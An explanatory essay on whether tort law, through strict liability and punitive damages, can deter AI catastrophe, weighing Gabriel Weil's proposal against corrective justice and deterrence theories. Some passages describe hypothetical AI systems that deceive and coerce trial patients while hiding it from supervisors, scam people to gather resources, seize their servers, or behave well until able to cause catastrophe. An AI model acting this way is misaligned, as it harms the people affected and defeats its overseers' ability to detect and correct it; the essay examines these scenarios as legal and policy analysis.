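# Corrective justice, civil recourse and the use of tort law to deter AI catastrophe

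## What a tort suit does and which harms it cannot repair

Tort law lets a person who has suffered certain kinds of wrong sue whoever committed it, usually for money. A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract, and the field covers car crashes, botched operations, punches, trespass, defamation and defective products. In recent years some American legal scholars have proposed using lawsuits to make the companies that build advanced AI systems pay for the risk of disasters so big that nobody could ever collect compensation for them. Gabriel Weil, a professor at Touro Law, has worked out the proposal in the most detail. Harvard Law School's notice for a talk he gave in February 2026, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), lists its main parts as liability without proof of carelessness, compulsory insurance, and extra damages aimed at risks too large to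 insure.

The proposal to use tort law to deter AI catastrophe is hard to reconcile with two schools in the philosophy of law. Corrective justice theorists hold that a person who wrongs another must repair the wrong or the loss it caused. Civil recourse theorists hold that tort law gives victims of legal wrongs a power to seek redress from those who wronged them. On both views, a tort suit is about what one party did to another, so steering an industry away from catastrophe seems to fall outside its purpose. The strength of this objection depends largely on how an ordinary suit works.

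### Who sues whom, and what they must prove

The injured person, called the plaintiff, starts the suit and names the defendant, without needing the police or a prosecutor. The plaintiff must show that each element of the tort is more likely than not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, juries hear these cases in American courts, while judges sitting alone decide most of them in the rest of the English-speaking world. The vast majority settle before trial.

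Negligence, which means injuring someone by failing to take reasonable care, produces more litigation than any other tort. An example is a motorist who hits a cyclist while looking at a phone. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) sets out the four elements of negligence.

- **Duty.** The motorist owed the cyclist reasonable care. Everyone on the road owes that much to everyone else, and some people owe more: a doctor must meet the standard that prevails in the medical profession.
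- **Breach.** The motorist fell short of that care by looking at the phone.
- **Injury.** The cyclist suffered a kind of harm that courts recognise. Broken bones and a broken bicycle qualify. Courts are much less willing to hear a negligence claim for purely financial loss, such as lost revenue.
- **Causation.** The cyclist would not have been hurt but for the breach, and the link between the two was reasonably direct and foreseeable.

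Courts measure breach against what a reasonable person would have done, and the defendant's best efforts are no excuse. In the leading English case, a farmer had heard that his hayrick might catch fire by itself. He tried to reduce the danger, made it worse, and burned down his neighbour's cottages. The court held him liable although it accepted that he had done his best. The carelessness itself must also have caused the damage. If the cyclist swerved so suddenly that even an attentive driver would have hit him, he recovers nothing.

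All of this already applies to AI companies. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung pointed out in Lawfare that a developer owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it. Plaintiffs have begun to rely on that duty. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the suit that the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, brought against OpenAI in August 2025. The family alleges that the company's chatbot encouraged him, and that OpenAI rushed it to market over the objections of its safety researchers. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable steps. The two sides are arguing about breach, and judges and juries have long handled similar arguments about cars and drugs.

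Because negligence requires an injury, a driver who reads messages at the wheel for an hour and hits nobody has not committed the tort, however many people he endangered. The police may fine him, but nobody can sue him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that tort law has no counterpart to criminal law's punishment of some failed attempts. The injury requirement is therefore a difficulty for a plan to make companies pay for disasters that did not happen.

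Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove breach. The defendant pays for the harm even if he took every reasonable precaution, though the plaintiff must still prove an injury and its cause. Courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, meaning uncommon ones that remain highly risky even when done carefully. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives two examples: rubble from a neighbour's dynamite strikes you, or the neighbour's pet tiger bites off your hand. A version of strict liability also covers commercial sellers of defective products, where the plaintiff must prove a defect but not carelessness. Whether an AI model counts as a product is unsettled because, as Ramakrishnan reports, no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service.

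### Where the money goes

A plaintiff who wins normally receives compensatory damages, which are meant to make good the loss. Someone who carelessly does $3,000 of damage to a fence pays its owner $3,000. The same principle applies to pain and suffering, though any figure is rough. In theory, the plaintiff should be indifferent between being injured and compensated and never being injured at all, but no sum achieves that for a lost limb or a dead child.

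In exceptional cases, American courts add punitive damages to compensatory damages to punish or deter especially bad conduct, which courts elsewhere very rarely do. Weil describes the main restrictions in Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. The defendant must have acted with malice or recklessness, and due process under the US Constitution limits the size of punitive damages relative to compensatory damages. A judge decides whether punitive damages are available, and a jury then sets the amount within those limits.

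Compensatory and punitive damages both normally go to the plaintiff. This is expected for compensation but odder for punitive damages, which by definition give the plaintiff more than he lost. A criminal court can imprison an offender as well as fine him, but the state must bring the case and prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and any fine goes to the state. Punitive damages serve some of the purpose of a fine with few of these safeguards. Lawyers and philosophers were arguing about how punitive damages fit into tort law long before anyone suggested using them against AI developers.

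A regulator writes rules, issues licences, and inspects or tests before anybody gets hurt, and can penalise a company for breaking a rule even if no one was injured. A tort court acts only after an injury, when it examines how the injury came about. But regulation can affect a tort suit. A court may automatically treat a violation of a binding safety regulation as negligence, and a plaintiff can use a company's failure to follow official but voluntary guidelines as evidence. A court may also read a regulatory statute as displacing tort claims on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. Legislators who want to keep both regulation and tort claims can add a clause saying so.

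### Who makes the rules

Judges built most of tort law case by case, basing each decision on earlier ones and on the facts of the dispute. In the United States it is mainly state law, so the rules differ somewhat between states. Building law through cases is useful when a technology is new, because victims can sue without waiting for a legislature to pass a statute. But it is slow, and a judge deciding one dispute is poorly placed to redesign the whole system.

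Legislatures can change any part of tort law, including rules made by judges, and they often do. Across the common-law world, statutes have replaced most suits over workplace accidents with schemes that compensate injured workers regardless of fault. New Zealand went much further and replaced negligence suits for personal injury with public insurance. On a smaller scale, California passed a law in 2025 that stops defendants from escaping civil liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. A philosopher who says that a new use would distort tort law is making a claim about the law's purpose and coherence, and a legislature could still adopt that use.

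### Harms that no judgment can repair

Everything so far assumes that a plaintiff can get to court, win, and collect, but Weil's proposal starts from cases where that assumption fails. He writes in the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation "would not be feasible". Talking to Filan, he names three ways compensation could become infeasible.

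Human extinction is the clearest example of a harm that a tort suit cannot repair. If an AI system kills everyone, no plaintiff or defendant is left. A somewhat smaller disaster could leave many survivors but damage society so badly that courts stop functioning. A right to damages is worth little without judges to award them and sheriffs to seize assets.

In the remaining case, the courts are open and the victims sue and win, but the damages exceed anything the company or its insurers could pay. Weil believes that liability policies now top out at around $10 billion. Filan compares this with the roughly $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a statistical life. At that value, the largest policy would cover about a thousand deaths. Tort awards for a death tend to be lower, partly because they leave out what the life was worth to the person who died, but they are of the same order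 of magnitude. A million deaths at $10 million each come to $10 trillion, a thousand times the largest policy. The company would go bankrupt and the victims would share what was left.

This financial limit can change, unlike the limit set by extinction. Weil used a threshold of $1 trillion, a hundred times what insurers now seem to offer, and he calls the true figure an open question. He would start by assuming a low limit and let companies prove that theirs is higher. A developer able to buy $100 billion of cover would then pay ordinary compensation for harms up to that size. How much AI risk counts as uncompensable therefore depends partly on the insurance market.

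These harms also weaken the incentive that liability is supposed to provide. A company worth $50 billion goes bankrupt and loses $50 billion whether it causes $100 billion of damage or $10 trillion. Under strict liability, a company that cared only about its own money would therefore spend nothing to reduce the larger disaster to the smaller one.

Other harms go uncompensated because the law gives the victim no claim, even though the courts work and the defendant has money. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, mentions election interference and a chain of events in which one company publishes its model, rivals learn from it, a leading laboratory hurries to stay ahead, and its hurried system injures someone. The victim could not plausibly sue the company that published first. The argument over corrective justice and civil recourse concerns the catastrophic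 cases, where victims would have a valid claim but could not bring it or collect on it.

### The objection, in two forms

No court can make a developer pay after such a catastrophe, so Weil wants courts to make developers pay for the danger earlier, through punitive damages in suits over smaller AI accidents that could have gone much worse. The plaintiff would have a real injury, but most of the award would reflect a danger to millions of other people who were not harmed. The defendant also might not have shown the malice or recklessness that courts now require for punitive damages. Weil acknowledges that existing doctrine is an obstacle. He thinks state courts have the power to change it and that legislatures would do so faster.

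One form of the objection, the distortion claim, is that a tort suit exists to settle what this defendant owes this plaintiff, so measuring the award by danger to strangers distorts tort law. The claim is an inference from theories that philosophers developed for more ordinary wrongs, and it is only as good as their account of what tort law is for, which many American lawyers would dispute. The Congressional Research Service lists deterrence among the purposes of tort law, alongside compensation and punishment. According to Ramakrishnan's *What Is a Tort?* (2026), the view that tort rules serve the welfare of society at large won over much of the American legal elite in the twentieth century but never caught on in other common-law countries, where judges and scholars tend to tie tort law to interpersonal morality. The distortion claim may well seem close to obvious to an English lawyer and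 puzzling to an economist at an American law school.

The other form is a claim about institutions: governments should prevent catastrophe through regulation, using rules, licences and inspections, and leave tort law to deal with the injuries that people actually suffer. The two forms are easy to confuse, because anyone who thinks tort law is the wrong tool will naturally turn to regulation as the familiar alternative.

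But the distortion claim does not establish the case for regulation, because showing that tort law was not made for a task does not show that regulation would do it well. Weil doubts that regulators know enough about frontier AI to write rules that would make it safe. If he is right, someone who fully accepted the distortion claim might still prefer a distorted tort law to an ineffective regulator. Courts and regulators are also not the only choices. A legislature could create a fine, a fee or a compulsory insurance scheme that makes developers pay for risk and stands outside tort law, much as workplace compensation schemes do.

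One can also want regulation without thinking that deterrence distorts anything. Ramakrishnan believes that justice between the parties lies at the core of tort doctrine, but he finds it plausible that preventing harm matters far more when the risks are gigantic. He still concludes that regulation is urgently needed, for practical reasons: a company cannot pay for harms that would bankrupt it, and the fear of being sued gives developers a motive not to look too closely at the dangers of their own systems.

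## The deterrence view and the plan to charge for catastrophes that did not happen

On the deterrence view, tort liability is justified because it gives people an incentive to avoid causing harm. A company that sells a risky product has good reason to think about its own costs and what its customers want, but much less reason to think about the risk to a passer-by. Economists call that risk an externality, a cost that falls on somebody outside the deal. If the passer-by can sue, the risk becomes one of the company's own costs, and the company will spend money to reduce it, just as it would to reduce its electricity bill.

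The externality from advanced AI could be enormous. Weil gave Filan the example of a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one in a million chance of destroying the world. The company's expected gain is $50 billion. If the company is worth $50 billion, the risk of its own destruction has an expected cost of $50,000. For the eight billion people alive, valued at the $10 million a life that US agencies use, the expected cost is $80 billion. Weil calls this a good bet for the company but a bad one for the world. On these figures it is only moderately bad for the world, and since customers often get more out of a product than its maker earns, someone could argue that it is worth taking. Liability is supposed to give the company a financial reason to make that comparison, which it otherwise lacks.

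### Making injurers bear the cost

This way of thinking about law is old. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1789 that governments should use sanctions only where they can deter people, which rules out using them on the insane. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1881 that the law should not move a loss from one person to another without a clear benefit to the public. The economic theory of tort took its modern form around 1970. Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and avoiding them, and Richard Posner read the negligence cases as requiring precautions that cost less than the accidents they prevent.

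In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell (2002) works through an example in which an injurer chooses how much care to take and an accident costs the victim 100.

| Care taken | Chance of accident | Expected accident loss | Cost of care | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Moderate | 10% | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| High | 8% | 8 | 6 | 14 |

Moderate care is best for society because it has the lowest total cost. Going from none to moderate costs 3 and saves 5, while going from moderate to high costs another 3 and saves only 2. An injurer who faces no liability considers only the cost of care, so he takes none. Under strict liability he also pays for the accidents, so his costs are the totals in the last column and he chooses moderate care. The court only has to make him pay 100 for each accident, without knowing what care costs or how well it works. Negligence can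 produce the same result only if the court knows enough to set the standard at moderate care, and Weil's case for strict liability rests partly on doubts that courts could do that for AI.

Even at the best level of care, one injurer in ten causes an accident. Under the deterrence view, some risk of an AI catastrophe is acceptable if the benefit is large enough, because the goal is not to have the fewest possible accidents.

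The injurer in the example would also take the same care if he paid his 100 to the Treasury instead of the victim. The victim matters to deterrence mainly as someone with a motive to sue. Weil more or less accepts this. He told Filan that when the defendant is a private company, deterrence is the more important function of tort law and compensation is "a happy byproduct".

### Whether fairness is worth a cost to everyone

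Kaplow and Shavell (2001) argue in *Fairness versus Welfare* that legal policy should depend only on its effects on people's welfare. In their view, ideas of fairness, including corrective justice, deserve no independent weight. They argue that anyone who gives such an idea independent weight will, in some situations, have to prefer a rule that leaves everybody worse off.

To simplify the argument, suppose everyone in a town both drives and cycles, and so is as likely to cause an accident as to suffer one. Take the figures from Shavell's table and add legal fees of 30 for each lawsuit. Without lawsuits, nobody takes care, and accidents cost each person 15 on average. With lawsuits, people take moderate care, which lowers the combined cost of care and accidents to 13, but the 10% chance of an accident adds 3 in expected legal fees, for a total of 16. A principle that people must always repair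 the losses they wrongfully cause would favour the lawsuits, even though following it would leave everyone in the town worse off by 1 on average.

Someone can hold the deterrence view and still accept that people care about fairness. Shavell thinks corrective justice clearly matters a good deal to people, especially after accidents, and an economist can count the satisfaction they take in it as part of their welfare. He and Kaplow object to counting fairness again as a separate reason.

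Their argument is weaker where people's positions differ, and hardly anyone is as likely to run a frontier AI company as to be hurt by one. A rule that costs developers money and protects the public makes some people better off and others worse off, so asking whether everyone loses does not settle whether to adopt it. A defender of corrective justice could also avoid the cases where it leaves everyone worse off by giving it weight only when no available rule would be better for everyone.

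Extinction brings the positions closer together, because it would kill the developers and their shareholders too. If charging companies for endangering strangers made extinction less likely, and the only obstacle were a principle about what lawsuits are for, people who held that principle would be accepting a higher chance of their own deaths.

### When some injurers escape

Shavell's table assumes that every victim sues and wins. Suppose that only half of them do. An injurer who takes no care expects to pay 7.5. Moderate care costs him 3 plus expected damages of 5, for a total of 8, and high care brings his total to 10. He therefore does best by taking no care. Doubling the damages in the suits that succeed restores the original totals, and he goes back to moderate care.

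The general rule takes only a few lines to derive. Let H be the harm and p the probability that an injurer who causes it has to pay. If a court that catches him awards total damages of D, he expects to pay p × D for each harm he causes. For that to equal H, D must be H/p. Compensatory damages already cover H, so punitive damages should make up the difference:

H/p − H = H(1 − p)/p

If a factory does $100,000 of damage and has a one in four chance of being held liable, total damages should be $400,000, of which $300,000 is punitive. If the factory is certain to be held liable, punitive damages should be zero.

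Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that deterrence ordinarily calls for punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. They allow a possible exception for people who gain illicitly from a malicious act. This test fits badly with American law, under which courts consider how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was and how rich the defendant is. Polinsky and Shavell also doubt that punitive damages do much to punish companies, since shareholders and customers often bear the cost rather than the culpable employees.

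Calandrillo (2012) argues that courts should award punitive damages where a wrongdoer could have escaped liability, even if his conduct was not egregious. Courts have resisted this conclusion. He would also abolish the Supreme Court's rough constitutional limit on punitive damages of ten times compensatory damages, which he thinks makes no economic sense. In his view, an injurer with a one in twenty chance of being held liable should pay compensatory damages plus punitive damages of nineteen times that amount.

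Other economically minded scholars have qualified the rule. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, compared three ways of setting penalties and found that under two of them, dividing the harm by the probability generally does not give the best figure. The need for the rule also depends on the liability standard. Suppose that in Shavell's example half the victims sue, but injurers are liable only for negligence, with the standard set at moderate care. An injurer who meets the standard pays 3 for precautions and owes no damages, while one who takes no care expects to pay 7.5. He will therefore take moderate care even without punitive damages. This means the rule matters most where liability is strict, as Weil wants it to be for advanced AI.

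### Moving the charge to a smaller accident

Nobody could obtain a judgment after human extinction, so p is zero, H/p is undefined, and no multiple of damages would help. Weil argues in a piece for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) that such risks can be charged for only indirectly, which is why his plan attaches the charge to a suit over a smaller accident.

He calls this pulling liability forward. It goes further than Polinsky and Shavell's rule because the extra money in Weil's plan stands for harm that could have happened but did not, whereas the extra $300,000 in the factory example stands for harm that factories like this one do to other people who never sue. An economist need not care about the difference, because a company deciding whether to release a system considers how much it expects to pay, not what the payments represent. This leaves open whether the difference matters to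 justice.

Weil's standard example is an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky new drug. When it has trouble recruiting volunteers honestly, it deceives and coerces patients into taking part instead of telling its human supervisors, and perhaps a few hundred of them fall ill and sue. The system was misaligned, meaning it pursued a goal its makers did not intend, and by luck the misalignment came to light in a way that did limited damage. Weil doubts the makers could have been sure beforehand that the chance of a catastrophic failure was below one in a million. He also imagines a system that scams people on the internet to build up resources, and perhaps takes over the server it runs on, before somebody shuts it down.

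His formula for dividing the punitive damages among such plaintiffs appears in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post that accompanied his 2024 paper:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

S is the plaintiff's punitive award. N is the total uncompensable harm expected from the defendant's conduct, with the size of each possible catastrophe multiplied by its probability. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages and CT is the total compensable harm, so CP/CT is the plaintiff's share of the compensable harm.

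The last fraction measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected with the catastrophe. EP is an elasticity, roughly the percentage by which the uncompensable risk falls when precautions reduce the plaintiff's kind of injury by 1%. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all compensable injuries.

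The weighting assigns more of the punitive damages to accidents that resemble the catastrophe. To avoid the largest awards, a developer has to prevent the injuries whose prevention also makes a catastrophe less likely. Fixing unrelated faults reduces its compensatory damages but leaves total punitive damages at N. Reducing N saves it money even if the number of ordinary accidents stays the same.

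The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested a simpler approach, meant to limit the discretion of judges and juries. In the version that Filan and Weil discuss, a court would go through a checklist of features of AI disasters and increase the punitive damages by a fixed formula for each one present. Weil replies that the formula is fairly arbitrary and that judges and juries would still have discretion because many of the features are matters of degree. He would welcome a better formula with quantities that are easier to estimate, and a legislature could write one into a statute.

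### What the award would come to

In the interview, Weil imagines a system that carried a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing a million people and a one in a million risk of wiping out humanity. He does not work out the total, but at $10 million a life and a world population of about 8 billion, the expected harm is about $81 billion.

- A million deaths come to $10 trillion, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of that is $1 billion.
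- Eight billion deaths come to $80 quadrillion, and a one in a million chance of that is $80 billion.

N is therefore $81 billion. Nearly all of it comes from extinction, whose probability is the less certain of the two. N would be $9 billion if the chance of extinction was one in ten million, and $801 billion if it was one in 100,000. The $10 million value for each life is also open to argument. Weil points out that wrongful-death law ignores the value of a life to the person who lost it, so taken literally it would set damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero, since no relatives would be left to suffer a loss. He wants legislatures to change that law, though he doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his plan would take it so literally.

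Suppose the system did $100 million of ordinary damage, half to the deceived patients, whose injuries have an elasticity of 1, and half to people hurt by a routine software fault, whose injuries have an elasticity of 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.6. Under the formula, the patients would receive a total of $67.5 billion in punitive damages, and the victims of the software fault would receive $13.5 billion. A patient with $1 million of injuries would receive $1.35 billion.

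Deterrence does not require the patient to receive the punitive damages, and Weil suggests that legislatures could send part of them to an AI safety fund. Sending all of them there would weaken the plaintiff's reason to ask for them.

A jury would have to estimate N from the position of a reasonable person at the time of training or deployment, because hindsight misleads in both directions. The accident shows that the system was probably misaligned, but it also makes a catastrophe from that particular system less likely, because the company will now withdraw it. Weil proposes that evaluators list the ways the system might cause a catastrophe and, for each, estimate the chance that it was capable of doing so and the chance that it would have done so if capable. Adding up the results gives a lower bound for N, since the evaluators may have missed some of the ways.

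Experts would disagree about these numbers, and Weil expects them to do so in front of the jury. He is not very worried about errors as long as they are not systematically biased, because a company deciding what to do considers the average award. This holds only if the company can pay even the largest awards. Suppose the right award is $40 billion and juries are equally likely to award $10 billion or $70 billion. A company worth $50 billion would pay either $10 billion or $50 billion, for an average of $30 billion, which is too little even though the juries are unbiased.

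Many dangerous systems will never injure anyone in a way that leads to a suit. If only one deployment in ten leads to a suit, and the company then pays $81 billion, its expected liability when it decides to deploy is $8.1 billion, a tenth of the risk it is creating. By Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, the award in the one suit should be ten times as large, or $810 billion.

Weil's formula can produce either figure, depending on how one reads CT. He defines it as the total *expected* compensable harm. A one in ten chance of $100 million of damage is an expected harm of $10 million. The plaintiffs' actual harm of $100 million is ten times that, so their shares add up to ten and their awards to $810 billion. But he also writes that estimating CT means working out how much compensable harm the system has done. That makes CT $100 million and the awards $81 billion. He says he wants developers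 to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause, which requires the larger figure.

A company worth $50 billion could not pay either sum. It would lose everything in the one deployment in ten that led to a suit, so its expected cost would be $5 billion, about 6% of the $81 billion. The company could be charged in full only if N were no more than $5 billion, which corresponds to a chance of extinction of about one in 16 million and no other catastrophic risk. Weil told Filan that an award based on a 50% chance of extinction would be too large, and that some cases would involve risks of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. But even at 1 in 1,000, the award would be $80 trillion. Once an award is big enough to bankrupt the company, a larger one adds nothing to its incentives. Ordinary compensation has the same problem with very large disasters.

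The plan could still change a company's behaviour a great deal, even though the charge is far too small by the standards of the theory. Leaving aside the cost of the small accidents themselves, the company in the example expects to lose about $5 million without the plan, because it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and going bankrupt. The risk of extinction adds a negligible amount. With the plan, the company expects to lose $5 billion, about a thousand times as much.

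Weil also wants to make liability insurance compulsory, partly because developers disagree about the danger. He gives the example of Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who did not take the risk of extinction seriously and might not worry much about being sued over it. Under Weil's scheme, a regulator would decide how much cover a system needs, and the developer could release the system only after persuading an insurer to sell that cover at a price the developer could afford. Release would then depend partly on an insurer, whose business is to be cautious. But an insurer can lose at most $10 billion on a $10 billion policy, so it has reason to worry about how likely an accident is but little reason to worry about how far the damage might exceed that amount.

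### What Weil concedes

Weil does not expect courts to adopt the plan. He thinks they might take the fairly modest step of extending strict liability to AI, but awarding punitive damages without malice or recklessness would be a much bigger step. When Filan said it made him nervous that courts had not followed Polinsky and Shavell after so many years, Weil agreed that it should, noting that the two are much more prestigious than he is. He still wants litigants to make the argument, because it would be worth a lot if a single state adopted it, and because a refusal would give legislatures something to overturn.

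Getting legislatures to act would also be hard. Weil acknowledges that they almost always limit liability when they reform tort law, and that many of the state legislators he has spoken to are afraid to oppose the technology companies. He hopes that there will eventually be enough political will to consider banning or pausing AI development, and that making companies pay for harm will then look moderate. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) already offers legislators a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable when they cause catastrophic harm.

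Weil also concedes that the plan depends on small accidents being likely before large ones. In another piece for LawAI, he writes that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks where such warning shots are unlikely. A very capable system might behave well until it could succeed in causing a catastrophe, leaving no earlier accident to sue over. Weil's partial answer is that deterrence only requires companies to expect that an accident might lead to a suit, and they cannot be sure which of their systems will fail early. If a statute announced the rule in advance, it could in principle work without anyone ever paying damages. But he accepts that some kinds of catastrophe may have no near misses, and that these would call for other policies.

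The collection problem makes this concession more serious. If small accidents are rarer, each award has to be larger to keep the expected payment the same, and a company can pay less of it. Weil also worries that developers might fix the failures that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the catastrophic risk. If they eliminated those failures, they would owe no punitive damages, however dangerous their systems remained.

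The plan also does little to prevent honest mistakes. If a system looked safe given everything anyone could have known, N is small and the prospect of punitive damages would not have stopped the company from releasing it. Weil responds that no policy short of a ban would have prevented the release either.

Finally, Weil concedes that the view of tort law as a matter of economic incentives "is not dominant", though he tends to hold it himself. He thinks Polinsky and Shavell's argument is very persuasive to people who share that view. But many people think punitive damages express society's disapproval of what the defendant did, which explains why courts ask for malice or recklessness. A strictly liable developer may not have been careless, and Weil recognises that making it pay for more than the harm it caused seems wrong to some people.

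## The corrective justice view

People who think it wrong to charge a developer for more than the harm it caused can appeal to a theory much older than economics. In Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle compared a wrongdoer and his victim to two lines of equal length. The wrongdoer has cut a piece off the victim's line and attached it to his own. If both lines began at 10 and the piece is 2 long, they now measure 12 and 8. A judge takes the piece off the longer line and puts it back on the shorter one.

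What Aristotle called corrective justice treats the two parties as equals, whatever their character. A decent man who wrongs a bad one must compensate him, just as the bad man would have to if he had done the wrong. Aristotle contrasted this with distributive justice, which divides something among people by a standard, such as food by need or medals by performance. A distribution can include any number of people, since each newcomer only makes the other shares smaller. Corrective justice always involves exactly two people, because the judge takes from one and gives to the other in a single move.

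### Weinrib on rights and duties

Aristotle's account fits theft well but most torts badly, because a motorist who breaks a cyclist's leg gains nothing that corresponds to the cyclist's loss. Aristotle acknowledged that "gain" is not really the right word for someone who has struck another person, but he continued to use it.

Ernest Weinrib, a law professor at the University of Toronto, thinks corrective justice can still be understood in terms of gains and losses. *The Gains and Losses of Corrective Justice* (Weinrib 1994) distinguishes two ways of measuring them. We can compare what people have now with what they had before, or with what they ought to have under the rule that governs how they treat each other. These comparisons often give different results. If somebody paves your driveway by mistake while you are away, you are better off but owe him nothing. If somebody walks across your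 land without permission and damages nothing, you are no worse off, but a court may award you a token sum because he broke a rule that protected you. If somebody injures you without being at fault, you are worse off but usually cannot recover anything.

Weinrib argues that Aristotle must have meant the second measure, by which the two are equal because each has what he is due. If the equal lines stood for equal wealth, the cyclist could sue only if he and the motorist had been equally rich before the crash. The cyclist has a right that the motorist not injure him carelessly, and the motorist has a duty not to do so. For Weinrib, the right and the duty are two sides of one relation, and so are the wrong the motorist did and the wrong the cyclist suffered.

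This gives Weinrib a test for any proposed reason for liability. In *Correlativity, Personality, and the Emerging Consensus on Corrective Justice* (2001), he holds that the reason must apply to both parties at once. Suppose the motorist is rich and the cyclist is poor. The motorist's wealth might be a reason to take money from him, but it does not favour the cyclist over anyone else who needs money. The cyclist's poverty might be a reason to give him money, but the money need not come from this motorist. Even together, these facts do not explain why this motorist should pay this cyclist. The fact that the motorist carelessly broke the cyclist's leg does explain it, because it is a reason both to take money from the motorist and to give it to the cyclist.

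Much of negligence law passes this test. Courts ignore a defendant's natural clumsiness, as they did with the farmer who did his best with the hayrick. They also generally refuse damages to a plaintiff who suffered only because he was unusually sensitive. They do so because each trait is a fact about one party alone. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, railway staff helping a man onto a moving train knocked a package from his arms. It held fireworks, and the explosion brought down some scales on a woman standing further along the platform. She lost her case because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the ruling, Judge Cardozo thought a defendant owes a duty only to people whom his conduct foreseeably endangers. The staff may well have been careless towards the man with the package, but she could not base her claim on a wrong to him.

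Deterrence fails the test because it gives separate reasons for charging the motorist and paying the cyclist. We charge the motorist to make motorists careful, and we pay the cyclist if the cyclist needs encouragement to sue. Neither reason is based on what happened between the two people.

### Coleman and Ripstein

Jules Coleman, who taught law and philosophy at Yale, starts from the loss and holds that people who are responsible for the wrongful losses of others have a duty to repair them. Johnson's *Explanation, Human Nature, and Tort Theory* quotes this principle from Coleman's 2001 book. Coleman had earlier used an example to distinguish it from fairness in general. A very poor man recklessly drives into a very rich one and destroys so much of the rich man's property that the two are now about equally well off. Even if they should have been equal all along, so that the crash made the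 distribution of wealth fairer, Coleman thinks the poor man inflicted a wrongful loss, which gives the rich man a claim to repair.

Arthur Ripstein, a philosopher and lawyer at Toronto, starts from the idea that people's bodies and property are their means of pursuing their own purposes, and that no one else may decide how to use them. On this account, if a motorist breaks a cyclist's leg, the cyclist's right to the leg survives as a claim that the motorist put things back as they were, as far as money can.

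Ripstein's view helps explain why many serious losses give no claim. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a defendant carelessly damages the only bridge to an island, and shops there lose their customers. The shopkeepers can recover only if they own the bridge, because otherwise the defendant has damaged somebody else's property, even though the shopkeepers have lost just as much money.

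The three differ in how they identify wrongs. Coleman's principle does not specify which acts are wrongs, much as the principle that criminals deserve punishment does not specify which acts are crimes, so he needs a separate theory for that. Ripstein's account already includes one, since it defines a wrong as an interference with what belongs to another person. Weinrib looks for the answer in the law itself, working back from the arguments that courts accept to the most general ideas behind them. He adds that private law treats people as able to choose purposes without having a duty to pursue any particular one, however worthy. He calls this idea "personality", and in 2001 he complained that Ripstein accepted everything in his account except this. The disagreement is small, because on both accounts tort law requires a company to avoid injuring people but does not require it to make the world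 safer.

Coleman and Weinrib also disagreed about who has to pay. In 1988 Coleman thought that justice settles whether a victim has a claim to repair but not how the claim must be satisfied, so the injurer need not pay it himself. His principle allowed for the "at fault" pool he had once proposed as a replacement for tort suits. Weinrib could not accept this as corrective justice, because the judge would make up the victim's loss without taking the amount from the wrongdoer. Coleman later put more weight on the responsible person's own duty, and Weinrib counts him among those who came to accept that the two parties' positions are inseparable. Civil recourse theorists deny that the duty to pay exists before the victim has sued and won.

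### Why only these two people?

Coleman argues against the economists in *The Structure of Tort Law*, a review of books by Steven Shavell and by William Landes and Richard Posner. He grants that economists can make sense of many individual rules, including both negligence and strict liability. His objection concerns a feature that nearly all tort suits share.

1. In a tort suit, the court decides whether a loss should stay with the victim or move to the injurer. Almost nobody else is a candidate. These two are in court because of something one of them allegedly did to the other in the past.
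2. A court that wanted to reduce the cost of accidents would look for whoever could prevent them most cheaply. Economists call this person the cheapest cost avoider.
3. Only research can show who that is, and it could be anyone. When one driver hits another, it might be the manufacturer of the car, even if the car had no defect. A manufacturer that had to pay for crashes might design cars to allow for bad drivers and lobby for safer roads.
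4. The aim of reducing accident costs therefore gives the court no reason to consider only the two drivers.
5. Since courts do consider only the two drivers, economists have to take this feature of tort law for granted. They cannot explain it by the aim they attribute to the law.

The same reasoning applies to the person who receives the money, since paying the Treasury would deter the manufacturer just as well.

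A lawsuit between two drivers fits the corrective justice view without further explanation. The injured driver claims that the other driver wronged him. A third party who could have prevented the crash more cheaply has no place in the suit, because the claim does not depend on anything the third party did.

Economists have an explanation for why tort suits are between the victim and the injurer. Somebody has to bring the suit, and victims will do it if they stand to gain. Posner describes the plaintiff as in effect a private attorney general, who receives damages for enforcing the law. He compares tort law with American antitrust law, which uses damages to encourage private suits against anticompetitive conduct. The injurer is the defendant because he is often someone who could have taken more care. Courts don't search the whole population for someone who could have avoided the harm at lower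 cost, because the search would be too expensive.

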